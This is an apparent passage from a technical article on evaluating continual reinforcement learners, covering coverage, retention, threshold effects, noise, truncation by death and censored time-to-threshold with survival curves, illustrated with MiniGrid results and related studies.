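Lillo and Cheney describe coverage as the fraction of tasks that reached the threshold "during initial training", which suggests that the learned score comes from the first visit to each task. Their results support this reading. On the maze revisit, Scratch-Reuse starts from its saved network and averages 0.97, while Scratch averages 0.13. If coverage included revisits, this difference alone would put Scratch-Reuse about 0.08 ahead. But its coverage is 0.30 and Scratch's is 0.33. Similar values are expected if only first visits count, because the two methods do the same thing on those visits.

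DFF averaged 0.995 on the key-and-door revisit, but coverage based on first visits leaves this out and makes DFF look as if it hardly learned anything. After two more tasks, its TR over all five was 0.01, so nearly every run must have fallen back below the threshold on key-and-door, losing at least some of what it had learned. Whether backward transfer includes that loss depends on which visit supplies the learned score, and the formula doesn't specify one.

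The reported TR of 0.24 for Scratch-Reuse is harder to explain. Scratch-Reuse averaged 1.00 on the key-and-door revisit and 0.97 on the maze revisit, and it saves its networks, so it should still be able to do both at the end and have a TR of nearly 0.40. The lower value would make sense if the final test used the networks saved after the first visits.

Reporting coverage separately for first visits and revisits would remove most of this ambiguity. A version of TR that excludes the last task would also help.

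### The share of learned tasks that a learner kept

Neither TR nor nBWT gives the fraction of learned tasks that the learner can still do. That fraction is

kept fraction = (number of tasks with both R(i,i) ≥ τ(i) and R(T,i) ≥ τ(i)) / (number of tasks with R(i,i) ≥ τ(i)),

counted over all tasks except the last. A learned tasks 1 to 3 and was below the threshold on all of them at the end, so its kept fraction is 0. Its TR of 0.25 came entirely from task 4. C kept both of the tasks it had learned, for a kept fraction of 1, and B's is undefined.

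It might seem enough to divide TR by coverage, but TR also includes tasks that were below the threshold at first and above it later. When all the measures cover the same tasks,

TR = coverage × kept fraction + (1 − coverage) × late fraction,

where the late fraction is the share of initially unlearned tasks that end above the threshold. If it is zero, TR divided by coverage gives the kept fraction. Otherwise the result is too high. For DFF in the reversed order it would be 200%.

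A reader can work out limits on the kept fraction without scores for each task in each run. It is at most TR divided by coverage, and at least (coverage + TR − 1) divided by coverage. In the scrambled order, TeLAPA had coverage of 0.91 and a TR of 0.18, so over all five tasks it kept between 10% and 20% of what it had learned. The last task alone could account for all of that TR, since one task in five is 0.20. In the original order, the upper limit for TeLAPA is 50%, and the formula gives no useful lower limit.

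The kept fraction depends only on whether a task stays above a threshold, so it can miss large losses and count small ones. With a threshold of 0.72, a task that falls from 0.95 to 0.73 is kept, but one that falls from 0.73 to 0.71 is not. The kept fraction matters most when a task is useless below some level of reliability, while nBWT is more informative about how much the learner lost.

### Results for EWC that don't fit together

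In the original order, EWC had a coverage of 0.41, an nBWT of −0.021 and a TR of 0.05. It therefore learned about two tasks per run and lost only 2% of its score on them on average. But it finished above the threshold on an average of only 0.25 tasks per run, so at least 1.8 of the roughly two tasks it learned must have fallen below the threshold.

This could happen if most of the learned scores were only just above their thresholds and then fell slightly below them. Large gains on some tasks could also offset large losses on others, but such a low TR means that very few tasks can have had large gains, since those tasks would end above their thresholds.

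Scores for each task might resolve this, but those for EWC conflict with the main results. EWC's success rates on the five revisits are 0.11, 0.47, 0.11, 0.00 and 0.01, which average 0.14, while the main table gives 0.487. The averages also disagree for L2Init and S&P, but match to within 0.01 for the other seven methods. EWC, L2Init and S&P are the only baselines with settings that Lillo and Cheney had to tune, so the two tables may come from different rounds of tuning.

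In discussing the results, they also name Scratch-Reuse as the best method on backward transfer, although its score of −0.054 is further from zero than EWC's −0.014. These figures are weak evidence of how well EWC remembers tasks.

### A threshold that its own reference usually misses

The thresholds are a tenth below the average best score of networks trained from scratch. Scratch's coverage is only 0.33, although one would expect it to pass most of the time.

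One likely reason is that averages hide all-or-nothing results. Suppose two of ten fresh networks solve a task perfectly and the other eight never succeed. The average is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.18, but only two of the ten pass. The threshold also uses each run's best score, while coverage uses the score at the end of training, which may be lower.

Scratch's success rates on the five revisits were 0.26, 0.48, 1.00, 0.00 and 0.13. It starts afresh each time, so its first visits should have had similar rates. The key-and-door task would then contribute 0.20 of its coverage of 0.33. Scratch almost never succeeded on the blocked-door task, so τ_min presumably sets the threshold there and Scratch falls short of it. The tasks didn't follow the intended order of difficulty, since fresh networks did perfectly on the third and poorly on the first.

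The success rate that counts as "learned" therefore differs between tasks. It is about 0.90 on the key-and-door task, but it may be much lower on "go to object" or the maze, because fresh networks did badly on those tasks.

Picking up the wrong object in Fetch ends the episode with no reward, according to the Farama Foundation's *Fetch*. With two objects, an agent that learned to pick things up but ignored its instructions would succeed about half the time. Scratch averaged 0.48 on Fetch and Scratch-Reuse 0.50, so their agents may well have ignored the instructions. If so, the threshold could be low enough for another such agent to reach it. That agent could also easily keep its score, because any later network that still picked up objects would succeed about half the time.

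A reference that doesn't depend on learners avoids some of these problems. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) rescales the rewards on each task so that 0 is failure and 100 is the result of a scripted oracle, a program written to do the task. A threshold of 80 on this scale would be hard to reach even if every fresh network failed. But someone has to write the program, and a learner that scores below it may have had too little training.

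Lillo and Cheney do something similar for their simulated robots, which earn reward continuously and have no natural success rate. They divide the average reward by a fixed reference value, such as 5,000 for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Finetune had the highest average on HalfCheetah, 0.38. Whether that is poor or reasonable depends on whether 5,000 was a sensible reference.

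### Reading coverage and retention together

Coverage and the fraction of learned tasks still solved together narrow down where a learner failed. The percentages for the MiniGrid methods are upper limits calculated from coverage and TR.

| Coverage | Learned tasks kept | Likely failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Most | None | None of the learners above |
| High | Few | Failure to retain | A; TeLAPA in the scrambled order (at most 20% kept) |
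| Low | Most | Failure to learn | C |
| Low | Few | Failure to learn and to retain | Finetune in the original order (at most 38% kept) |
| Zero | Undefined | Failure to learn; retention unknown | B |
| Below TR | Not known from TR | Failure to learn at first, followed by later learning | DFF in the reversed order |

"High" and "low" depend on the threshold, and with few test episodes a learner can cross it by luck.

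Low coverage shows that a learner didn't reach the threshold, but not why. The task may be too hard for any network of that kind. The learner may have needed more training than the budget allowed. Or earlier training may have reduced the learner's plasticity, in which case a fresh network would have learned the task within the same budget.

Changing the task order helps to separate these explanations. With the same tasks and budget, Finetune's coverage was 0.37 in the original order, 0.62 in the reversed order and 0.77 in the scrambled one. Scratch stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 because order makes no difference to a learner that starts afresh on each task. Finetune could therefore have learned many of the tasks it failed to learn in the original order if its earlier training had been different.

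Poor exploration is another possible cause when rewards are sparse. Lillo and Cheney repeated the experiment with a small training bonus for reaching situations the agent had rarely seen in the current episode. DFF's coverage rose from 0.09 to 0.46 and Finetune's from 0.37 to 0.72, while TeLAPA's fell from 0.50 to 0.32. The thresholds may also have changed, if the researchers recalculated them from Scratch runs with the bonus. But DFF's average success on revisits rose too, from 0.388 to 0.710, so the tasks had not been too hard for it. In the original experiment, it had probably found the rewards too rarely to learn from them.

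A method can have lower coverage than Scratch without having lost plasticity. L2Init and DFF both had much lower coverage, but they differ from Scratch on the first task, before any earlier training could do harm. L2Init's penalty holds the weights near their starting values, and DFF uses a different kind of unit, so either could learn slowly even in a fresh network. A proper control would train a fresh DFF network on each task, with the same budget, and compare it with the DFF network that went through the whole sequence. TeLAPA's higher coverage may also be partly due to a larger budget, since it used about 86 million extra steps to build its archives and test candidates.

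*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for robots. It measures intransigence against a single-task model, with the sign reversed, and interprets a negative average as loss of plasticity. It also gives credit for each completed step of a task, which helps to distinguish a robot that nearly succeeded from one that never got started. An all-or-nothing score would count both as failures.

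A negative result in this comparison may reflect a poor starting point rather than a reduced ability to learn. An agent that has just learned never to touch obstacles may begin the blocked-door task with the wrong habits and need extra time to unlearn them. Training both networks for longer would help tell these explanations apart. If the older network catches up, it had a poor starting point. If it levels off below a fresh network that passes the threshold, lost plasticity is more likely.

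## How the cut-off, noise and selection change the result

Coverage, nBWT and TR all depend on which tasks count as learned. An evaluator decides that by comparing a noisy score with a chosen threshold, so the same learner can get quite different results.

### Moving the threshold

Learner C lost 0.05 on each of the two tasks it had learned, falling from 0.90 to 0.85 on task 1 and from 0.80 to 0.75 on task 3. Here are its results at three thresholds that an evaluator might reasonably choose.

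| Threshold | Coverage | nBWT | Learned tasks kept | TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.78 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 1 of 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.88 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0 of 1 | 0 |

C counts as having kept everything it had learned when the threshold is 0.72, and nothing when it is 0.88. Its nBWT hardly changes, because C lost a similar share of its score on both tasks. The threshold also changes the ranking. Learner A has a TR of 0.25 at all three thresholds, because it ends with 0.90 on the task it has just practised. It therefore ranks behind C at 0.72, level with it at 0.78 and ahead at 0.88.

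An evaluator can plot the result for every threshold instead of picking one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends these curves, called performance profiles, for reinforcement learning in general. With N runs on each of M tasks, the curve's height at threshold τ is the fraction of all M × N scores above τ.

A continual learner needs two curves, one for its learned scores and one for its final scores. At any threshold, the first curve's height is its coverage and the second's is its TR. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the area under each curve equals the average score, so the area between them is the average drop in score over all tasks, which is 0.04 for C and 0.33 for A. The curves also show where on the scale the drops happened. A's curves differ from 0.30 to 0.90, while C's differ only in three ranges,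 each 0.05 wide. C therefore looks forgetful only if the threshold falls in one of those ranges, and its retention looks perfect otherwise.

Curves for two learners often cross, and then no single ranking holds at every threshold. Agarwal and colleagues found this with two agents trained on Atari video games, IQN and Rainbow. IQN seemed better at thresholds of at least twice the human score and worse below that.

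The result also depends on whether the curve counts runs or tasks. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) averages each task's results over runs, so its curves give the percentage of tasks above each score. Averaging hides a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO, the learning algorithm in Lillo and Cheney's experiments, 100 times on a pendulum swing-up task. About 30% of the runs failed. If the failures scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the average would be 0.70. At a threshold of 0.72, a curve that counts tasks would record the task as failed, while a curve that counts runs would show 70% of runs passing.

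### Moving the reference

A threshold defined as a share of another learner's score changes with that score. *ARROW* sets its threshold at 85% of the best median score that any method in the comparison reaches during training. On six Atari games in their default order, DreamerV3, an existing agent, had the highest peak at 2.01, which put the threshold at 1.71. The study's own method peaked at 0.80 and reached the threshold in none of its five runs. With the games in reverse order, the study's method peaked at 0.81, but DreamerV3 peaked at only 0.30. The threshold fell to 0.69, and the study's method reached it in three of five runs.

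A third comparison, in which the agents visited each game twice, isolates the effect. Against DreamerV3, the threshold was 0.99 and three of the five runs passed. When the study compared the same five runs with two variants of its own method, which had lower peaks, the threshold fell to 0.78 and all five passed. *ARROW* acknowledges that such a threshold favours methods with higher peaks, but considers a shared maximum the fairest common benchmark. A shared maximum holds every method in one comparison to the same standard, but the pass counts can't be carried over to another comparison.

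Lillo and Cheney's thresholds depend only on networks trained from scratch, so adding a rival doesn't change them, but they are still estimates. Suppose a fresh network has an even chance of solving a task perfectly or failing completely, and the experimenter trains five of them. The threshold is then 0.9 times the fraction that succeed, which is 0.36 if two succeed and 0.54 if three do. A learner with a steady success rate of 0.50 would pass in half of such experiments, depending only on how many of the fresh networks happened to succeed.

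### Noise near the threshold

Test scores are noisy too. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 0.70 and never changes, and the threshold is 0.72. The experimenter tests it on 50 episodes, the number Lillo and Cheney use for each candidate for TeLAPA's archive. The agent needs 36 successes to pass and averages 35, so it passes about 45% of the time. In the tests it passes, its measured score averages 0.76. Later tests will still average 0.70, so the experimenter will see an average loss of about 0.06 although the agent has forgotten nothing.

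This is regression to the mean: as with a best past score, the evaluator has selected a score for being high. The size of the error depends on how close the true rate is to the threshold:

| True success rate | Chance of passing | Average measured score when it passes | Apparent loss at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5% | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 45% | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 94% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
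| 0.90 | Almost 100% | 0.90 | 0.00 |

For the agent at 0.70, nBWT would average about −0.07. The kept fraction is worse, because the agent also passes the second test only 45% of the time and so would seem to have lost more than half of the tasks it had learned. Ordinary backward transfer averages zero here because it includes the tasks that failed the first test, which had an average measured score of 0.65 and seem to gain about 0.05. An evaluator should therefore suspect noise when scores fall on learned tasks and rise by a similar amount on unlearned ones.

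The remedy is to use separate tests for selection and for measurement, as *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* does for best past scores. Here, one batch of 50 episodes is used to decide whether the task counts as learned, and a second batch, run on the same saved network, provides the learned score. The second batch averages 0.70, so the apparent loss disappears.

A second batch doesn't fix the kept fraction, because that measure applies the threshold again at the end. One option is to count a task as learned at 0.72 but as lost only below 0.60. The unchanged agent would then fall below the lower limit in about 5% of tests, but a real fall from 0.72 to 0.62 would no longer count as a loss. More episodes also help, but slowly. With 500, the agent would pass 18% of the time and, when it did, still show an apparent loss of 0.03.

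Repeated testing makes it easier to pass by luck. In its single-pass experiments, *ARROW* tests the agent nine times while it trains on each task, and a run passes as soon as one score reaches the threshold. With nine independent tests of 50 episodes, the agent at 0.70 would pass at least once 99.5% of the time. The study runs 256 episodes per test on its CoinRun tasks and 16 on Atari. If scores vary as much between episodes on Atari as on CoinRun, the standard error is four times as large on Atari.

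Such rules can change which method seems better. Agarwal and colleagues examined two Atari agents, DER and CURL. CURL's published results put it ahead of DER, but they came from a testing rule that involved taking a maximum. Under the same rule, DER scored far above those results.

### Averages over different tasks

Each method's nBWT is an average over the tasks that method learned, so the averages for two methods may cover different tasks. Suppose two learners, J and K, train on two easy tasks and two hard ones, then a fifth task that the average leaves out.

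| Learner | Easy task 1 | Easy task 2 | Hard task 1 | Hard task 2 | nBWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | −10% | −10% | Not learned | Not learned | −0.10 |
| K | −6% | −6% | −50% | −50% | −0.28 |

J has a better nBWT than K, although K kept more on both tasks that J learned. K's average is worse only because K also learned two hard-to-retain tasks that J did not.

Medical statisticians call the equivalent problem truncation by death. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) describes a trial that measures patients' quality of life one year after they join. This outcome is undefined for patients who have died by then. Leaving them out means comparing only survivors, and the treatment may have affected who survived. If it did, the survivors in the two groups are different kinds of people, even if the trial assigned treatments at random.

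For example, suppose 60 of every 100 patients are robust and survive with or without a drug, with a quality of life of 80 either way. The other 40 are frail and survive only with the drug, with a quality of life of 40. Survivors average 64 with the drug and 80 without it, so the drug seems to harm quality of life even though its only effect is to save the 40 frail patients.

The usual solution sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. Some would survive either way, some only with the treatment, some only without it, and some not at all. Only the first group, the always-survivors, have a quality of life under both treatments, so only for them can anyone define the treatment's effect on it. Write S¹ and S⁰ for survival with and without treatment (1 if the patient lives), and Y¹ and Y⁰ for the outcomes. The survivor average causal effect, which *Causal Inference* (2017)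 traces to work by Rubin in 2006, is

SACE = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | S¹ = S⁰ = 1].

Comparing continual learning methods by the share of the score that remains at the end, on the tasks each method learned, is like comparing treatments by the quality of life of the patients who survived. J's nBWT covers only the easier tasks, while K's also includes harder tasks that K learned and J did not.

### Comparing only the tasks that both methods learned

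A doctor can't identify the always-survivors, because each patient receives only one treatment. Gonçalves and colleagues note that finding them requires strong assumptions. An experimenter can see which tasks both methods learn by training both on the same tasks. On the two tasks that both J and K learned, the average relative change is −0.10 for J and −0.06 for K, so K now ranks first.

Comparing learners only on the tasks both learned removes the mismatch between easy and hard tasks, but it gives K no credit for the two hard tasks, so the evaluator still has to report coverage. Few tasks may be left, and a third learner may share a different set with each of the first two, so the pairwise results may not fit into one ranking. J may also have retained the shared tasks more easily because it faced less interference. K went on to learn two hard tasks after the easy ones, whereas J learned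 neither, and a learner that rarely earns a reward may change its weights less.

Repeated runs complicate the matching. If one method learns a task in 12 of 20 runs and another in 5 of 20, it isn't obvious which runs to compare. Pairing them by random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, means little when the methods use the random numbers differently. A workable compromise is to average each method's loss on a task over the runs that learned it, then weight every shared task equally. The five successful runs may still be unusual, for instance because early exploration happened to go well.

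The shared set can also change with the length of the sequence. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) raises this concern for long medical studies, where the group of always-survivors can shift during follow-up. In Lillo and Cheney's experiments, S&P had a better nBWT than TeLAPA with five tasks (−0.414 against −0.629) but a worse one with eight (−0.656 against −0.581). The longer sequence changed both the tasks included in each average and the amount of later training, and we can't tell from the averages which of these reversed the order.

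*Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes* lists two ways to handle deaths in clinical trials besides estimating the effect on always-survivors. One is a composite outcome that includes death, for instance by giving patients who die the worst possible score. TR works like this, because it counts a task that the learner never learned as a failure. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) points out that a composite has a clear causal meaning but mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome. TR likewise mixes learning with retention.

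The other approach is to estimate what the effect would have been if every patient had survived. *The estimands framework*, a primer on a guideline for clinical trials, objects that researchers usually can't specify how the patients would have avoided death. With learners, an experimenter often can, by training each one until it reaches the threshold before moving on. But slower learners then get more practice, which may itself affect how much they retain, and some learners may never reach the threshold.

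### Undefined values and averages over runs

If a run never learned a task, its nBWT is undefined rather than missing, because there is no retention on that task to estimate. Filling in a typical value from other runs therefore makes no sense. If a computer fails before the final test, the final score is missing, and the experimenter can repeat the test or estimate limits for the score. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) makes the same distinction in medicine between truncation by death, where there is no outcome to record, and censoring, where the outcome exists but nobody recorded it. A results file should mark undefined and missing values differently.

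The result also depends on whether nBWT is averaged over runs or over learned tasks. Suppose one run learns four tasks and loses half its score on each, a second learns one task and loses nothing, and a third learns none, so its nBWT is undefined. Averaging the values for the first two runs gives −0.25, which weights those runs equally. Pooling the five learned tasks gives −0.40, which weights the tasks equally. Either can be reasonable if the paper states which it used and how many runs and tasks the average covers. Those counts should also appear next to any confidence interval.

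### How many runs and tasks a claim needs

Five runs provide very little evidence about whether a method can learn a task. If three of them pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is 15% to 95%. If none pass, the upper limit is still 52%. An experimenter needs nearly 100 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 40% and 60%.

Agarwal and colleagues reached similar numbers from real results. They trained each of five agents 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the conclusions varied. Published studies had mostly used three to five runs. Using the median score across games, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement.

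They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and needs fewer runs. This is risky for coverage, because the lowest quarter may be exactly the runs that never learned. Applied to the pendulum task alone, it would discard 25 of the 30 or so failures. Tanaka and Mahmood add that a standard error describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks with more runs, even if a third of them still fail. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

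Agarwal and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly redrawing runs at random, separately for each task. That suits benchmarks where every task has its own training run. In continual learning, one network trains on all the tasks in turn, so a bad start can spoil several scores at once. The evaluator should instead redraw whole sequences, keeping the scores from each run together.

More runs can't make up for having few tasks or only one task order. Lillo and Cheney's 20 runs gave a confidence interval of only ±0.04 for Finetune's coverage in the original order, but its coverage roughly doubled when they scrambled the tasks. The interval covers the probable result of repeating the experiment with new random seeds and the same five tasks in the same order. A more general claim about continual learning needs results from several orders and more than five tasks.

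## Time to competence on a first and a second visit

To find out how quickly learner A could regain task 1, an experimenter has to train it on the task again and time its return to the competence threshold.

Time to threshold (TTT) is the amount of training a learner needs to reach the threshold on one visit to a task. If t₁ is the time on the first visit and t₂ the time on a revisit, savings is the share of the original training that the learner is spared:

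savings = (t₁ − t₂)/t₁.

A learner that needed 4 million steps the first time and 1 million the second has savings of 0.75. Savings of zero means relearning took as long as the original learning, and a negative value means it took longer. If the learner is still above the threshold when the revisit begins, t₂ is 0 and savings is 1. A high value can therefore come from good retention or fast recovery, and testing the learner just before the revisit distinguishes the two.

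The idea comes from psychology. In work published in 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much less effort he needed to memorize them again. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) describes relearning as psychology's first formal measure of forgetting and traces its use on catastrophic forgetting to Hetherington and Seidenberg in 1989. They found that the forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, published the same year, looked less severe when they measured relearning instead of remaining performance.

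Savings depends heavily on its denominator, the time taken on the first visit. Suppose one learner takes 10 million steps on the first visit and 5 million on the second, while another takes 2 million and 1.5 million. Their savings are 0.50 and 0.25, so the first learner ranks higher, even though the second was faster on both visits. A paper that reports savings should also give both times.

### How the set-up affects the time

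Reinforcement learning studies usually count environment steps, the individual actions an agent takes, while studies of classifiers tend to count examples or weight updates. The choice matters when a method does extra processing. For example, a network that rehearses nine stored examples alongside each new one processes 10,000 examples for every 1,000 new ones.

TeLAPA's extra 86 million steps are on top of the training budget that all the methods in Lillo and Cheney's experiment shared. They average 8.6 million per visit over ten visits. The overhead looks much smaller in running time, since a full TeLAPA run took about 20 hours and a Finetune run about 15. TeLAPA's memory use peaked at 53 gigabytes, compared with 10 for Finetune.

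The experimenter also has to decide how long the learner must stay above the threshold. The agent in the earlier example has a constant success rate of 0.70, and each test requires a success rate of 0.72 over 50 episodes. It passes a single test about 45% of the time, so on average it first passes on about the second test. If it has to pass three tests in a row, it needs 18 tests on average. The stricter rule prevents many lucky passes, but it also records a later time for competent agents, unless the experimenter uses the time of the first of the three passes.

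Infrequent tests distort short times the most. Lillo and Cheney trained simulated running and hopping robots for 1 million steps per visit, in blocks of 50,000 steps, and used five episodes per evaluation. Suppose a robot tested after each block needs 210,000 steps to learn a task and 10,000 to relearn it. The recorded times would be 250,000 and 50,000 steps, so the measured savings would be 80% instead of the true 95%. With only five episodes per test, luck could easily move either time by a block or more.

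### Four optimizers, two measures of forgetting

Ashley and colleagues compared retention with relearning in small networks trained by four optimizers, which are rules for changing the weights to reduce error. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in the direction that reduces the current error. SGD with momentum also carries over part of the previous changes. RMSProp scales each weight's change according to the size of its recent gradients, and Adam combines momentum with this scaling.

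The researchers took four of the MNIST digits and split them into two subtasks of two digits each. They did the same with Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothing. Each network trained in four phases, on the first subtask, the second, the first again and the second again, seeing one example at a time. It moved to the next phase once it had kept a running accuracy of 90% for five consecutive steps. The researchers measured retention as the accuracy on the first subtask after the second phase, and relearning by comparing the length of the first phase with that of the third.

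Every network had therefore learned the first subtask before it could forget it, though slower optimizers got more training.

On MNIST, RMSProp had by far the best retention, but plain SGD was clearly the best at relearning. On Fashion MNIST, retention was below 0.001 for all four optimizers, far below the chance level of 0.25, presumably because the networks labelled almost every old image as one of the two newer classes. Retention therefore could not separate the optimizers on Fashion MNIST, but relearning did, with the same pattern as on MNIST. Adam did poorly throughout.

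The optimizer settings probably affected the size of these differences. Ashley and colleagues chose each optimizer's learning rate to minimize the total length of the four phases, which partly rewards fast relearning. They also varied momentum strength and RMSProp's averaging period. Less momentum reduced forgetting, and a shorter averaging period hurt retention more than relearning. Neither optimizer outperformed plain SGD on relearning at any of these settings.

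Ashley and colleagues advised against using Adam where forgetting is likely, but they tested only shallow networks on simple tasks and left open whether the advice holds for deeper networks. The more useful result today is that the two measures disagree. On MNIST, measuring only retention would have led to a different choice of optimizer than measuring only relearning. They recommended reporting both, and added that relearning may matter more when limited resources make forgetting unavoidable and the learner has to regain its skills quickly.

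### Relearning times in MiniGrid

Lillo and Cheney report average times to threshold for their sequence of five MiniGrid tasks and five revisits. The times below are in millions of environment steps, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

| Method | Average time | Mean success on revisits |
|---|---|---|
| TeLAPA | 3.35 ± 2.09 | 0.706 |
| Scratch-Reuse | 5.49 ± 2.33 | 0.525 |
| Finetune | 6.55 ± 2.42 | 0.588 |
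| S&P | 6.86 ± 2.34 | 0.463 |
| DFF | 8.04 ± 2.26 | 0.388 |
| EWC | 9.67 ± 2.01 | 0.143 |
| L2Init | 9.74 ± 2.03 | 0.120 |

Their main results exist in two versions, which differ for EWC, L2Init and S&P. The values above come from the version that agrees with their success rates for individual revisits. (The other version has 9.54 million for L2Init.) The version used here also explains most of the earlier puzzle about EWC. EWC's coverage is 0.05 instead of 0.41, so it had learned hardly any tasks that it could forget. S&P, instead of TeLAPA, has the worst backward transfer in this version, at −0.330.

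TeLAPA's average time is 2.14 million steps shorter than Scratch-Reuse's. Lillo and Cheney take this as evidence that storing many networks per task is better than storing one. But if the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.9 million to 5.2 million steps, so these times alone don't show which is better. The gap between TeLAPA and L2Init is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

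An average over tasks can also be far from the result on any one of them. Scratch-Reuse starts the key-and-door and maze revisits with saved networks that can already do the tasks, so it should reach the threshold almost at once. It never succeeded on the blocked-door revisit, so its average of 5.49 million combines near-instant recoveries with complete failures.

The meaning of such an average depends on the training budget and on how the researchers handled runs that never reached the threshold. Lillo and Cheney state neither for MiniGrid. EWC and L2Init rarely succeeded on revisits, and their averages are just under 10 million steps. That would be expected if the budget was 10 million steps per visit and each failed run counted as 10 million.

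The confidence intervals don't fit that explanation, though. If no time could exceed 10 million, the interval around an average of 9.74 million over 20 runs could be at most about ±0.8 million, but the reported interval is ±2.03 million. Either the budget was larger or the researchers calculated the intervals in some other way.

### Runs that never reach the threshold

A run is censored if it ends before reaching the threshold, so we know only that its time to threshold exceeds the budget. Suppose learners G and H each have ten runs, with a budget of 10 million steps per run. All of G's runs reach the threshold at 4 million steps. Four of H's runs reach it at 2 million, and the other six do not reach it within the budget. The table shows their average times in millions of steps.

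| Treatment of the censored runs | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Enter the budget as their time | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Enter their true time, if it were 30 million | 4.0 | 18.8 |

Leaving out the censored runs makes H look twice as fast as G, although H failed more often than it succeeded. The more often a learner fails, the more this average depends on its fastest runs. Entering the budget as the time for each censored run puts the two in the right order but understates the gap, because the missing times are all at least 10 million. If some of H's runs would never have reached the threshold, H has no finite average time.

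Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They plot a survival curve, S(t). Here, S(t) is the fraction of runs that have not reached the threshold by time t. G's curve stays at 1 until 4 million steps and then drops to 0. H's curve drops to 0.6 at 2 million steps and stays there. Unlike any single average, the curves show that H is faster when it succeeds but usually fails.

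When runs stop at different times, a simple fraction no longer works. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each run for as long as it lasted:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all times tᵢ up to t at which some run reached the threshold.

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that reached the threshold at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were still training and below it just before tᵢ. Suppose two of ten runs reach the threshold at 2 million steps, a computer fault stops two others at 3 million, and three more reach it at 5 million. After 2 million steps the curve is at 0.8. Six runs are still training just before 5 million steps and half of them reach the threshold then, so the curve falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This assumes that the stopped runs were as promising as the rest. If the experimenter stops runs because they look hopeless, the estimate will be too optimistic.

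The restricted mean time is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen horizon h:

restricted mean = ∫₀ʰ S(t) dt = E[min(t*, h)],

where t* is the time at which a run reaches the threshold. With h at 10 million steps, it is 4.0 million for G and 6.8 million for H. These match the averages with the budget entered as the time, and they always will if every run has the same budget and h equals it. What changes is the claim. As an estimate of how long H needs to learn the task, 6.8 million is too low. As the average amount of training that H uses below the threshold during its first 10 million steps, it is correct.

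The horizon can change the ranking. With a horizon of 5 million steps, the restricted mean is 4.0 million steps for G and 3.8 million for H, so H ranks slightly ahead. A paper should therefore report the horizon and the fraction of runs that reached the threshold along with the restricted mean.

The median time to threshold can be calculated despite censoring as long as more than half the runs reach the threshold. G's median is 4 million, and H's is known only to be above the budget. *ARROW* describes its time to threshold as a median number of frames, but its formula instead gives the first time at which the median score across runs reaches the threshold. If noisy runs each cross the threshold briefly at different moments, the median crossing time can be finite even though the median score never reaches it.

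Censoring causes a further problem for savings, because either visit can fail. With a budget of 10 million steps, there are four cases:

| First visit | Second visit | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at 4 million | Reached at 1 million | 0.75 |
| Reached at 4 million | Not reached | Below −1.50 |
| Not reached | Reached at 3 million | Above 0.70 by the formula, but the learner had never learned the task |
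| Not reached | Not reached | Unknown |

If the experimenter records the budget as the time to competence whenever a learner fails, a learner that fails on both visits gets savings of zero, the same as one that relearned the task no faster. A learner that fails on the first visit and succeeds on the second gets savings of 0.70, even though it had never reached the threshold before. Experimenters should therefore compute savings only over tasks learned on the first visit, and report coverage alongside. Comparisons between methods then need to use the same tasks, as with nBWT.

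Relearning times can also mislead. When Lillo and Cheney added the exploration bonus, TeLAPA had the shortest average relearning time, at 3.79 million steps compared with 4.25 million for S&P. But TeLAPA's coverage was only 0.32, while S&P's was 0.73. Some revisits must have been to tasks the agent had not learned the first time, so the averages mix relearning with learning for the first time.

### Recovery as a trend, a ratio or an area

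DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on lifelong learning machines in 2018. Five teams in the programme built systems for settings such as household robots, drones and the strategy game StarCraft. In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) describe the measures they developed to evaluate these systems and one they abandoned, Performance Recovery.

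Performance Recovery is the slope of a straight line fitted to a system's recovery times over its lifetime. A recovery time is the amount of training the system needs to regain its previous score after a drop. Recovery times of 100, 80 and 60 learning experiences give a slope of −20 per recovery, so the system is recovering faster with practice. Times of 1,000, 980 and 960 give the same slope, although each recovery takes much longer. If the system fails to recover after the next drop, there is no fourth time to add, and the slope stays at −20.

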